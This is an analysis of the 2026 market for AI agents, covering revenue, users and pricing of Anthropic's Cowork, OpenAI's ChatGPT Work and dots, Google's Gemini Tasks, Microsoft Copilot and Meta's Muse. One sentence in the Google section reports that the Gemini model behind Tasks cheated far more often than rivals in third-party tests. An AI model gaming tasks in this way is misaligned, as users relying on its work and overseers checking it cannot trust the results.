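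Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, expected Cowork to reach a wider audience than Claude Code, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Predicts Demand For Cowork Agent To Dwarf Claude Code*. In its October filing, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's adoption had "outpaced" Claude Code's at the same point after launch. That could easily have happened even if a smaller share of customers had tried Cowork, because Anthropic had grown so much. Its revenue in the first half of 2026, Cowork's first six months, was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, when Claude Code was new.

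*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic sells metered use and subscriptions and has no advertising. Without ads, Anthropic has less reason than OpenAI to build a huge free audience. In June, Siegler summed up OpenAI's two problems: "Anthropic is attacking the business while Google is attacking the usage."

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually wants millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. The company also warned investors that human reviewers may not keep up with such agents, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. For example, if Cowork accepted a supplier's terms on a customer's behalf, a court might have to decide whether the customer had agreed to them.

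Anthropic has also built features for consumers. It added health data to Claude's phone app the same day it launched Cowork. In November 2026 it began letting subscribers in the United States link their bank accounts and ask about their own spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore moving toward each other from opposite sides, as Jenny Xiao told the Financial Times in June.

### Anthropic's revenue and its operating loss

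Anthropic's sales were $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It took in more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The third-quarter figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the earlier ones come from Rijo.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result |
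|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million |

The revenue Anthropic added fell from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Its percentage growth fell too, as nearly always happens when a company gets bigger. Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

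Anthropic's operating expenses rose 65% in the same quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss isn't evidence that Anthropic sells its agents for less than they cost to run.

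The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. This plan for cheaper computing is risky because the long contracts lower the cost of each task only if demand for agents keeps growing enough to use the capacity.

### How much comes from coding and from businesses?

Claude Code is the "biggest catalyst" of Anthropic's growth, the analyst Rolfes said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and in February 2026 it was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts Anthropic's total annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it averaged about $19 billion over the first quarter of 2026. Claude Code therefore brought in somewhere between 13% and 28% of Anthropic's revenue in February.

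The share from coding in general must be higher, because companies also pay Anthropic to use its models in their own coding products, and that money doesn't count as Claude Code revenue.

Office users bring in much less. Rijo found in the filing that enterprise customers pay an average of under $75 a month for each employee who doesn't write code. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 75 million such users to match its third-quarter revenue. This is the best available evidence on how much companies pay for office work delegated to agents, and it suggests that in 2026 they were still paying mostly for software development. The average could rise quickly if office workers started giving agents their main tasks, which use more tokens.

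Businesses clearly supply much of Anthropic's revenue, although the exact share is harder to establish. Nearly half comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which serve companies and developers. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than $8 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each, so losing one of them would hurt. About 11,900 other customers pay more than $100,000. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies.

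In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp sells company cards and expense software, so it sees what its customers buy. Its data may miss companies that get Claude through a cloud marketplace, because they pay Amazon or Google. Ramp also has some connection to Anthropic as a customer, since one of its employees praises the product in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. But the result is harder to dismiss because Ramp counts payments rather than opinions.

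Anthropic's dependence on businesses also exposes it to changes in their budgets. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic has responded by making its models cheaper to use. It told investors that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

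### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Developers can use an agent from one company with a model from another. Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, and GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, include coding agents that can run on models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Copilot began in 2021 as a tool that suggested the next few lines of code and later became more of an agent.

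Both products compete with Claude Code and Codex while buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make those rivals. If Anthropic charged more for its models, Cursor would have to raise prices or accept a lower margin, while Anthropic could keep the price of Claude Code the same.

In return, these products make it easy to change models. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it and did not restore it until July 1. A team using Claude Code had to switch to another Claude model, but a team using Cursor could try one from OpenAI without learning a new tool.

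The overlap makes market shares hard to interpret. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts Claude's share of enterprise coding at 54%. If that figure measures which models are used, a programmer who uses Claude inside Cursor adds to Anthropic's share, despite being Cursor's customer. The figure probably comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor that benefits when the company looks strong. If so, it dates from late 2025, before Codex's rapid growth, and is a poor guide to what developers were choosing a year later.

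### Did coming second help OpenAI?

"Going first has its weaknesses sometimes," Andrew Ambrosino told Big Technology when asked how OpenAI would compete with Anthropic. Anthropic's experience with Cowork gives this some support. Cowork took six months to expand from the Mac to the web and phones, while ChatGPT Work launched on all of them at once. Anthropic also spent those months showing companies what an office agent was for, which must have made ChatGPT Work easier to sell.

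But OpenAI did not learn carefully from its rival's mistakes. It copied the Claude app, which Siegler considered "a tangle of toggles". OpenAI's main change to the layout was to open in Work instead of chat, and it had to reverse that within a week.

OpenAI did better on price and access. At the launch, it stressed that its products would be cheaper and more widely available than its rivals', according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils long-awaited "super app" as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies*. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the smallest version of GPT-5.6 could complete a task about as well as the largest for a fifth of the cost. Work also has a free version that lets people try an agent before they pay, which Cowork has never offered.

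On September 16, Anthropic started merging Cowork with chat so that people no longer had to choose a mode, which ChatGPT still required. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities only when a task needs them.

This partly avoids the problem Ambrosino described in July, that OpenAI often can't tell what a user wants. The model doesn't have to commit to one type of response at the start, so someone who asks Claude to compare three suppliers can get a paragraph first and then ask for a spreadsheet in the same conversation. But Anthropic advises people who keep hitting their usage limits to tell Claude when they want only a quick answer rather than a file, which suggests that it sometimes does more than they wanted.

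### What matters when no model stays ahead

Ben Evans (2026) argued in July that the leading labs "jump ahead of each other every month or two" and that none has a lasting lead. He saw the same pattern in products, citing ChatGPT Work, which did much the same as Cowork.

New models come out quickly, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI kept a lead for long. Anthropic alone had eleven model launches between February 5 and October 7, 2026, or about one every three and a half weeks. In the spring, PitchBook reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by more than ten percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. In July, Artificial Analysis used a different test, of professional tasks, and put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with the newer Claude Fable 5.

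By December, however, which company led depended on the task. Anthropic's models dominated Artificial Analysis's tests of long office projects, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best in Poeltl and colleagues' financial modeling test. A company with one particular job to do may therefore find one model clearly more useful than another, even if the two look equal on average.

If AI models often perform about equally well, the software around them matters more. GPT-6 Astra did much better on those financial models in Codex than in ChatGPT. PitchBook similarly argued that Anthropic's real protection was Claude Code, which customers had built into their own development process, rather than its benchmark scores. Switching agents means rewriting instructions, reconnecting services and retraining people, while switching models can take a few clicks.

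Distribution is harder to judge. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions more users than Claude, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers. Companies evidently don't choose a product for its large audience when a competitor has a better tool for work they already want done. Audience size may matter more now that the tools are similar, and OpenAI can show Work to everyone who opens ChatGPT. Anthropic relies heavily on cloud marketplaces whose owners also compete with it for users.

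In the same newsletter, Evans gave a reason to doubt that either product or distribution will be enough. Most people are not tool-builders, he wrote, and often don't notice that they have a problem a tool could solve. Even someone who does notice may not be able to fix it, because the process involves hundreds of colleagues and data the company has to control centrally. The consultant can hand over her own receipts today, but to change how her whole company handles expenses, somebody has to redesign the process, get it approved and persuade everyone else to use it.

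## Assistants from Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta already own products that people use every day, and in 2026 all three were adding agents to them. Google is the biggest threat to ChatGPT because it runs the email, calendar, browser and phone software that a personal agent needs, and in November it made its agent free in six countries. Microsoft holds the files and calendars of hundreds of millions of office workers, but many of its newest agent features still required early access or an extra license. Meta's agent, Muse, is free and reached more than 10 million accounts in about six weeks. The available figures don't yet show that owning popular products gets people to delegate tasks to an agent.

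### Google's agent, from $100 a month to free

In May 2026, Google launched Gemini Spark, an agent inside its Gemini chatbot app. Spark could use Gmail and Google's other Workspace office apps, websites the user had signed in to, the user's location, and a browser and computer in Google's cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US*. Users can also save instructions as skills and set tasks to start at a certain time or when a condition is met, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to Google AI Pro users in the US*. ChatGPT Work has much the same features.

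The price fell quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| May | AI Ultra subscribers in the United States | $100 to $200 a month |
| July | AI Pro subscribers in the United States | $20 a month |
| July | AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries | $100 to $200 a month |
| November 17 | Everyone in the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India | Free |

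The subscription prices come from Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*.

In October, Google also made its Spark agent easier to find by moving it from a menu to Gemini's home screen, under a button labeled "Task", as Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*. Google now calls the agent Tasks, and people switch between Chat and Tasks much as ChatGPT's users switch between Chat and Work.

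The November version can phone businesses. Josh Woodward, a vice president at Google Labs, asked Tasks to book a service when his minivan's check-engine light came on. It called two nearby dealerships and found an appointment that fitted his Google Calendar, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026). Tasks disclosed on the call that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls. Woodward also used it to find out why an electric bill was so high. These are a Google executive's examples from the launch, so they illustrate what Tasks can do but not how often it succeeds.

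Tasks can sign in to supported accounts through Google Password Manager and pay with Google Pay, according to 商傳媒's *Google日常AI代理更名Tasks 即日起開放免費使用* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. Each user's tasks run in a separate virtual machine. Users can set a budget and must approve a payment before Tasks makes it.

The model behind Tasks, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated far more often than OpenAI's newest models in Gray Swan's tests. Google's approval steps could stop some of this behavior, but the higher rate is a good reason to be careful with an agent that can use saved passwords.

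In October, Google announced a separate Gemini agent for companies. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) describes how it could prepare a meeting briefing by searching emails, finding documents in Drive and checking the latest figures in Sheets. It also works in Slack and Microsoft 365, and a company can give its agents their own email addresses. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) quotes the phrase "a single universal agent for work", which is close to what Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI predicted in June. In October, only enterprise customers in a private preview could use the Gemini agent.

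The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 650 million in October 2025, and became Google's fourteenth product of that size, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*. Google had announced 900 million in May. The app therefore gained roughly 35 million users a month both before and after Spark's launch, so the agent made no visible difference to its growth. It could hardly have made one, since only paying subscribers had access. (The figure is also not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly total, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once or twice a month.)

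### Copilot in Microsoft's office software

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and has its own app on Windows and other systems. Its most likely users are people whose employers already pay for Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office. Employers were paying for 470 million individual licenses, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026).

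Microsoft did not disclose how many people use Copilot when it reported its results in October, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave growth rates. Daily users rose by nearly 50% in the July to September quarter and more than fivefold over the year, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Four quarters of 50% growth would multiply the total by about 5.1, so the two figures are consistent with steady growth through the year. They don't show how many users Copilot has, since a fivefold rise could be from 2 million to 10 million or from 20 million to 100 million.

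Companies buy a Copilot license for each employee and, for some agent work, also pay for credits that Copilot uses as it runs. Microsoft planned to turn on this usage-based billing by default on December 1 for Copilot Business licenses, which are for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, so a company with 300 seats could use up to 1.2 million credits a month unless someone changed the limit. The reseller that manages the company's licenses can set it to zero.

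This avoids OpenAI's problem with flat subscriptions, because a customer that delegates longer tasks pays more. It also means the customer bears the cost when an agent uses more computing than expected. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office customers to accept this kind of pricing more slowly than programmers have.

At its Ignite conference on November 17, Microsoft announced that it was adding Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code to Copilot (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). In *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), the independent newsletter Office Watch counted 215 features across all the conference's announcements. Only 76 of them, or 35%, were generally available, and most of those 76 were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It reported that Autopilot, Workspaces and Code all required Microsoft's early-access program, an extra license or both. Ordinary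 Office users got a new home screen in the Copilot app that day and the ability to use Office inside the app.

TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's plan for company-wide agents with the usual focus on agents for individuals. The plan is a sensible answer to Ben Evans's point that one employee with a good agent can't change a process involving hundreds of colleagues. Microsoft already runs the software that many of those colleagues use to store and share files. But customers will need more than previews to find out whether the plan works.

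### Microsoft as OpenAI's partner and competitor

Copilot uses more than one model. In its auto mode, software routes each request to the model that should give the best combination of quality, speed and cost. About 90% of Copilot queries used this mode by October. GitHub Copilot likewise offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nadella argues that this protects customers from being stuck with one supplier. In July he told analysts that for a company "models are an input" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Microsoft benefits from this view because it sells the software around the models. If a router picks the model, most employees won't know or care which one wrote their summary, and Microsoft can move work from OpenAI to a cheaper supplier without changing the product. Booking.com faces the same risk of being replaced inside ChatGPT.

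Yet Microsoft also earns a lot from OpenAI. OpenAI paid it $10 billion between July and September 2026, presumably mostly for computing power, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The site uses AI to help produce its articles, so the figure needs some caution. On the October call, Nadella dismissed the idea of relying on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". Millward took this as criticism of other suppliers, but if the $10 billion figure is right, Microsoft itself got about 11% of its $92.3 billion in revenue that quarter from OpenAI alone.

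Microsoft therefore gains when people use ChatGPT more, unless they use it instead of Copilot. Depending on Microsoft is safer for OpenAI than depending on a pure competitor, since Microsoft would lose a very large customer if ChatGPT failed. The arrangement is still awkward because OpenAI's payments help fund a company that sells to the same offices. In June, Siegler expected that OpenAI would have to fight "their old friend Microsoft" over superapps.

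### Muse, Meta's personal agent

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. People can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send emails, book travel and fill out forms, or work on longer tasks, such as a yearlong exercise plan, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Each user's agent and data sit on a dedicated virtual machine. Like a dot, Muse can also suggest ideas without being asked, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

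Once users connect Google Workspace, bank accounts and other services, Muse can pay their bills or make reservations for free, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), which retells Platformer's reporting. Meta has huge social networks but no major email or calendar service, so Muse depends on Google for much of its information about a user's week.

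Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Muse the "centerpiece" of the company's plans. He expects it to become a "personal superintelligence" for billions of people and to earn more per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Muse is free, but it facilitates purchases (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*), so Meta could earn money from shop fees or paid recommendations. Paid recommendations would make users wonder whether a hotel Muse picked was the best one for them.

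Meta also planned to sell the Muse Charm, a strapless smartwatch for talking to the agent, by the end of 2026. Having its own device would make Meta less dependent on Apple and Google, whose operating systems most people use to run Meta's apps. In late September, Meta (2026) started a new division to sell AI to businesses, which puts it in competition with Google and Microsoft for business customers too.

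More than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week, according to The Information. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21. That is about 3% of the two countries' adults, a lot for a six-week-old agent. But some of these people may have tried Muse once and left, so the number of active users could be lower.

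Threads, the text-based social network Meta launched earlier, had 100 million users in five days. It was available in far more countries than Muse, and people could join with an existing Instagram account and start reading immediately. To get much out of Muse, people have to think of a task and trust it with their email or bank account, and Meta's enormous audience doesn't remove either requirement.

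### Arranging a trip around a work calendar

An architect in Chicago has to spend two days at a building site in Denver in March. With invented details, an assistant would have to do the following:

1. Find two days in a row when she has no meetings that she can't move.
2. Look through her email and files for other limits. The site manager is away on Thursdays, and the firm pays at most $180 a night for hotels.
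3. Find flights and a hotel that fit.
4. Sign in, book and pay.
5. Put the trip in her calendar and suggest new times to the people whose meetings she will miss.

The four companies have different ways into her calendar and the travel sites:

| Assistant | Calendar and email | Booking and paying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Tasks | Google's own, if she uses them | Cloud browser or Chrome, saved passwords, Google Pay, phone calls |
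| Copilot | Microsoft's own, if her firm uses Microsoft 365 | No travel or payment service as familiar as Google's |
| Muse | A connection to another company's service, such as Google Workspace | Its own browser |
| ChatGPT | Plugins for Google's or Microsoft's services | Cloud browser or her own browser, and ChatGPT Wallet for some people with dots |

If she keeps her calendar and email with Google, Gemini can do nearly the whole job using Google's own services. It could also phone a small hotel to ask whether she can check in at midnight, unless the hotel has opted out of such calls.

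If the firm uses Microsoft 365, Copilot starts with an advantage. The limit on hotel prices is probably in a company document, and the colleagues whose meetings she wants to move also keep their calendars in Outlook. She may not be allowed to give another assistant the same access, because the firm's administrators can decide which outside apps connect to its accounts. They have already accepted Microsoft by storing the data there but would have to approve OpenAI or Meta separately, so the employer may be a bigger obstacle for ChatGPT than Microsoft is.

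ChatGPT can do the same planning once she or the firm has connected the accounts, and it doesn't matter much which suite they use. The connections are extra places for something to fail, though. Suppose the trip needs access to five services and each outside connection works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five will work on 0.95⁵, or 77%, of trips. If the assistant's owner runs three of the services and those never fail, the figure rises to 0.95², or 90%. (These percentages are made up, but Shipper had trouble with permissions and browser connections when he tested a dot.)

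All four assistants may be unable to book the flight. Chicago and Denver are both hubs for United Airlines, which bars unauthorized personal AI agents, and Google's control of Chrome doesn't give it a right to book on an airline's website. United (2026) wrote that it would restrict these agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators, so a travel site's plugin wouldn't reliably get around the ban. It warned that an agent could spend a customer's miles by mistake, and said that a person has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing prohibited, such as explosives.

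The architect would have to buy the plane ticket herself, which takes a few minutes once she knows which flight she wants. Her assistant could then read the confirmation email, book a hotel near the site and rearrange her meetings. For this trip, access to her inbox and calendar is more useful than control of the browser, because most of the tedious work is fitting the trip around other people's schedules.

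### What ChatGPT gains and loses without a platform

ChatGPT's most obvious advantage is its name. Many people who want help from an AI will open ChatGPT without considering anything else. But they are used to asking it questions rather than giving it work. OpenAI's 2025 agent had the same name and audience, and most of its users soon left. Someone who already uses Gmail may find it easier to try the agent Google puts next to their inbox.

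Its independence is probably more durable. The architect may use Outlook at work and Gmail at home, and the same ChatGPT account can connect to both. Google's business agent has a similar range but was still in private preview in October. Companies that don't want to depend further on Microsoft or Google also have a reason to buy an assistant elsewhere, although Anthropic can offer them the same independence.

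That independence makes ChatGPT rely on access that its rivals control. Google decides what outside apps may do in Gmail and Google Calendar, and Microsoft decides the same for Outlook. ChatGPT's browser extension also runs in rivals' browsers, such as Chrome and Edge.

Shutting ChatGPT out completely would hurt Google or Microsoft, because their business customers want their software to work together and Google's own agent for companies needs access to Microsoft 365. They are more likely to keep the newest or most convenient features for themselves. Google has already given Tasks access to saved passwords and Google Pay, so users don't have to set up a new way to sign in or pay. Retailers have fewer reasons to cooperate. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, so even a company as large as Meta can't count on access.

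Price is a more immediate threat to OpenAI than a sudden loss of access. Google and Meta can fund free agents with advertising revenue. Two weeks after Google made Tasks free, OpenAI brought dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents*. OpenAI's free plan includes some agent work through ChatGPT Work in the desktop app. But people who mainly want an assistant to watch their inbox and book appointments may see little reason to pay for one.

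Owning the platform isn't decisive. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers without owning an office suite, a phone system or a popular browser. Those customers were buying largely for programming, where an agent mainly needs access to the code. Platform owners should have a bigger advantage with personal errands, which require access to a calendar, an inbox and a way to pay.

Regulation may weaken that advantage in Europe. A settlement with the European Commission requires Google to give rival assistants on Android access to comparable functions by July 2027, according to TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026). TNW notes that "comparable" is hard to define while Google doesn't offer its own agent there. As of September, Spark was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Google had given no reason. Such rules can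 also delay products. Apple decided not to launch its rebuilt Siri in the European Union with iOS 27, blaming demands that it give rival assistants the same access. For now, these gaps help OpenAI, which already offers dots in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.

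## Whether use and revenue moved from chat to agents

In late September 2026, about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users were using its coding and office agents. OpenAI's revenue shifted more than its usage, with business customers supplying about 40% of revenue in June and more than half by early November. But OpenAI doesn't publish what it earns from agents, and some of the business revenue comes from ordinary chat accounts. The company's losses also still exceeded its revenue.

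### User numbers on one scale

The table gives the latest weekly figures for OpenAI's main products. The ChatGPT total comes from a December press briefing that Bloomberg reported and DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

| Product | Weekly users | Who can use it | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as a whole | more than 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Anyone | Free, or $8 to $500 a month |
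| Codex alone | more than 5 million (July 9, 2026, the last clearly separate figure) | All plans, in the desktop app | Draws on the plan's usage allowance |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work together | more than 35 million (September 29, 2026) | All plans in the desktop app, paid plans on the web and phones | Draws on the plan's usage allowance |
| Dots | No published figure | Plus, Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and Enterprise customers in a beta | From $20 a month |
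| ChatGPT Images | No published figure (4 billion images a week in November 2026, including those made by other companies' programs) | All plans | Free with limits, more on paid plans |

In July, Codex had 5 million weekly users, about 0.5% of ChatGPT's nearly one billion. In late September, 35 million people used Codex or Work, which was 2.9% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. Johnston and colleagues found that under 1% of individuals used Codex, but their measure differs because it covers 28 days and leaves out company accounts.

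Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported at the end of July that ChatGPT was about to pass a billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to hit by the end of 2025. Growing from 900 million had taken about five months, but ChatGPT then apparently added another 200 million in two. Unlimited free text chats, which began in August, may explain some of the jump. A broader count may also explain some of it, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could cover more than ChatGPT. In December, though, OpenAI gave 1.2 billion as the number for ChatGPT itself.

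Some people may also be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause this. Duplicates wouldn't change the agents' share much. If the 1.2 billion users were really 1 billion people, and the 35 million contained no duplicates, the share would be 3.5%.

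ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users by December. In February, OpenAI had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the December total includes both groups, the number of paying users grew by about 70% while the total number of users grew by a third, and the paying share rose from about one in fifteen to one in twelve. That supports OpenAI's belief that it could turn free users into customers. It doesn't show how many people subscribed for the agents, and someone on the $8 Go plan counts the same as someone paying $500.

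Agents take up far more of OpenAI's computing than their user numbers suggest. If a share *u* of users have an agent, and each of them uses *k* times as many tokens as everybody else, the agent users account for

*uk* / (*uk* + 1 − *u*)

of all tokens. When 0.5% of users had an agent, each would have needed to use 199 times as much as other people for the group to reach half the total. At 2.9%, 33 times is enough. The June data imply that individual Codex users generated at least about twenty times as much output there as the average individual did in ChatGPT. If that held for all 35 million, they would account for about 38% of tokens. People who first tried an agent after July probably use it less than the enthusiasts of June, so the true share could be lower.

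### What people ask ChatGPT

The usual baseline is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study OpenAI published in September 2025 with economists from Harvard and Duke. It separated "asking", where people want information or advice, from "doing", where they want ChatGPT to produce something. Asking made up nearly half of all prompts, more than doing, as Johnston and colleagues note. "Doing" includes drafting an email that the user still has to send, so it falls well short of delegating to an agent.

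OpenAI has since used the same instructions to classify newer requests. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the files the company released on October 26, 2026. A model had sorted a million requests a month for 27 months, all from adults with consumer accounts.

| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
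| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related requests on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The timing suggests that the last row doesn't show people moving their work from the chatbot to agents. In the 2025 study, work was already under 30% of consumer requests in June 2025, when Codex was two months old. If the two sets of data are comparable, work's share of chat fell before there were many agents to move to, and it hasn't fallen since.

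Although work's share of requests fell, the number of work requests still rose if total requests grew by more than 60% over the period. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by more than 70% between mid-2025 and September 2026 alone, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often over time. People therefore almost certainly sent the chatbot more work requests in 2026 than in 2024, though other requests grew faster.

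Programming is the category most likely to have moved from chat to agents. Total requests would have had to nearly triple over two years to keep the number of programming, maths and data requests steady. That growth is possible, but programmers could also have switched to Codex or Claude Code. The data exclude both, so anyone who switched would no longer be counted.

The mix of people sending requests also changed. Users aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of requests in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. If a retired teacher joins ChatGPT to ask about her knee, programming's share of requests falls even if programmers send as many as before.

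OpenAI also left out company accounts and people who had opted out of having their conversations used for training. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much work people have delegated. They do show that people were still using ChatGPT mostly for advice, writing, pictures and facts nearly four years after it launched.

### What people give to agents

Johnston and colleagues, whose study is the main source on delegated work at OpenAI, used a model to sort Codex requests by what the user wanted done. They found that tasks closely tied to software were the most common in every group. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of organisational users who had used Codex in the previous 28 days rose from barely above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026.

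The same article presents requests for tasks that would take a person over an hour as saving over an hour of work. The actual saving is the time the task would have taken minus the time spent writing the request, checking the result and redoing failures.

Running time is a better measure of how much work people hand over to agents. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees in the top 1% had recently reached about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running 24 hours a day. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran Codex only occasionally, although the heaviest individual users increased their daily running time by about 50% during the period studied.

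Token output at OpenAI grew even faster. In June, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens across ChatGPT and Codex as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. These figures measure the volume of text, so they don't show how much more work employees did.

Consumers do have some uses for agents. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, whose early users gave it shopping, travel, learning and career tasks as well as office work. The Axios reporter had her own agents fill out expense reports, book hair appointments and report frequent package thefts from her lobby. Most people don't have packages stolen that often, but a person with several tasks that are similarly repetitive, dull and easy to check has a reason to set up an agent.

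### How OpenAI charges for agent work

ChatGPT Work and Codex draw on usage allowances in the same way. Longer jobs use more of the allowance, so two subscribers on the same plan can get very different numbers of tasks, such as fifty small edits to a web page or three large financial models. When the allowance runs out, subscribers can wait for it to reset or, on some plans, buy prepaid credits for extra use.

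OpenAI had three Pro plans by the end of September, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The new $500 plan had the largest allowance and included Astra Ultrafast, a faster version of the GPT-6 Astra service. Subscribers to the cheaper plans couldn't get Astra Ultrafast even by buying credits.

OpenAI had trouble deciding how much work to include in its subscriptions. In September it told some Pro 200 subscribers that their allowance would shrink. On October 29 it canceled that cut and doubled the Work and Codex allowances of Pro 100 and Pro 500. For a subscriber who uses the whole allowance, doubling it halves what OpenAI earns per task. The increase may still pay off if it stops people from moving to Claude, or if most subscribers never come near the limit.

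Company administrators can set a default limit on credits for everyone, a different limit for each group, and exceptions for individuals. An employee who runs out can request more, and the administrator can see the project details and reasons before deciding.

Dots fit poorly into a flat monthly price. Altman said OpenAI started with Pro because dots need a lot of computing. With a chatbot subscription, people who rarely use it help pay for those who use it every day. A dot keeps checking the inbox whether or not its owner opens the app, so fewer subscribers are cheap to serve. Starting at $100 a month gave OpenAI more revenue per dot and fewer dots to run while it learned what they cost.

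### When a subscriber costs more than she pays

OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends to process a token. Suppose, for illustration, that a million tokens cost it $1 and that two people each pay $20 a month for Plus.

The first user asks 20 questions a day at 5,000 tokens each, which is 3 million tokens in a 30-day month. Serving him costs OpenAI $3 and leaves it $17.

The second user gives an agent ten jobs on each of 22 working days. If every job takes twenty steps, each job uses 290,000 tokens at the token counts given earlier for the loop. Her 220 jobs use 63.8 million tokens and cost OpenAI $63.80, so it loses $43.80 on her. It would break even at about 69 jobs a month, or roughly three per working day.

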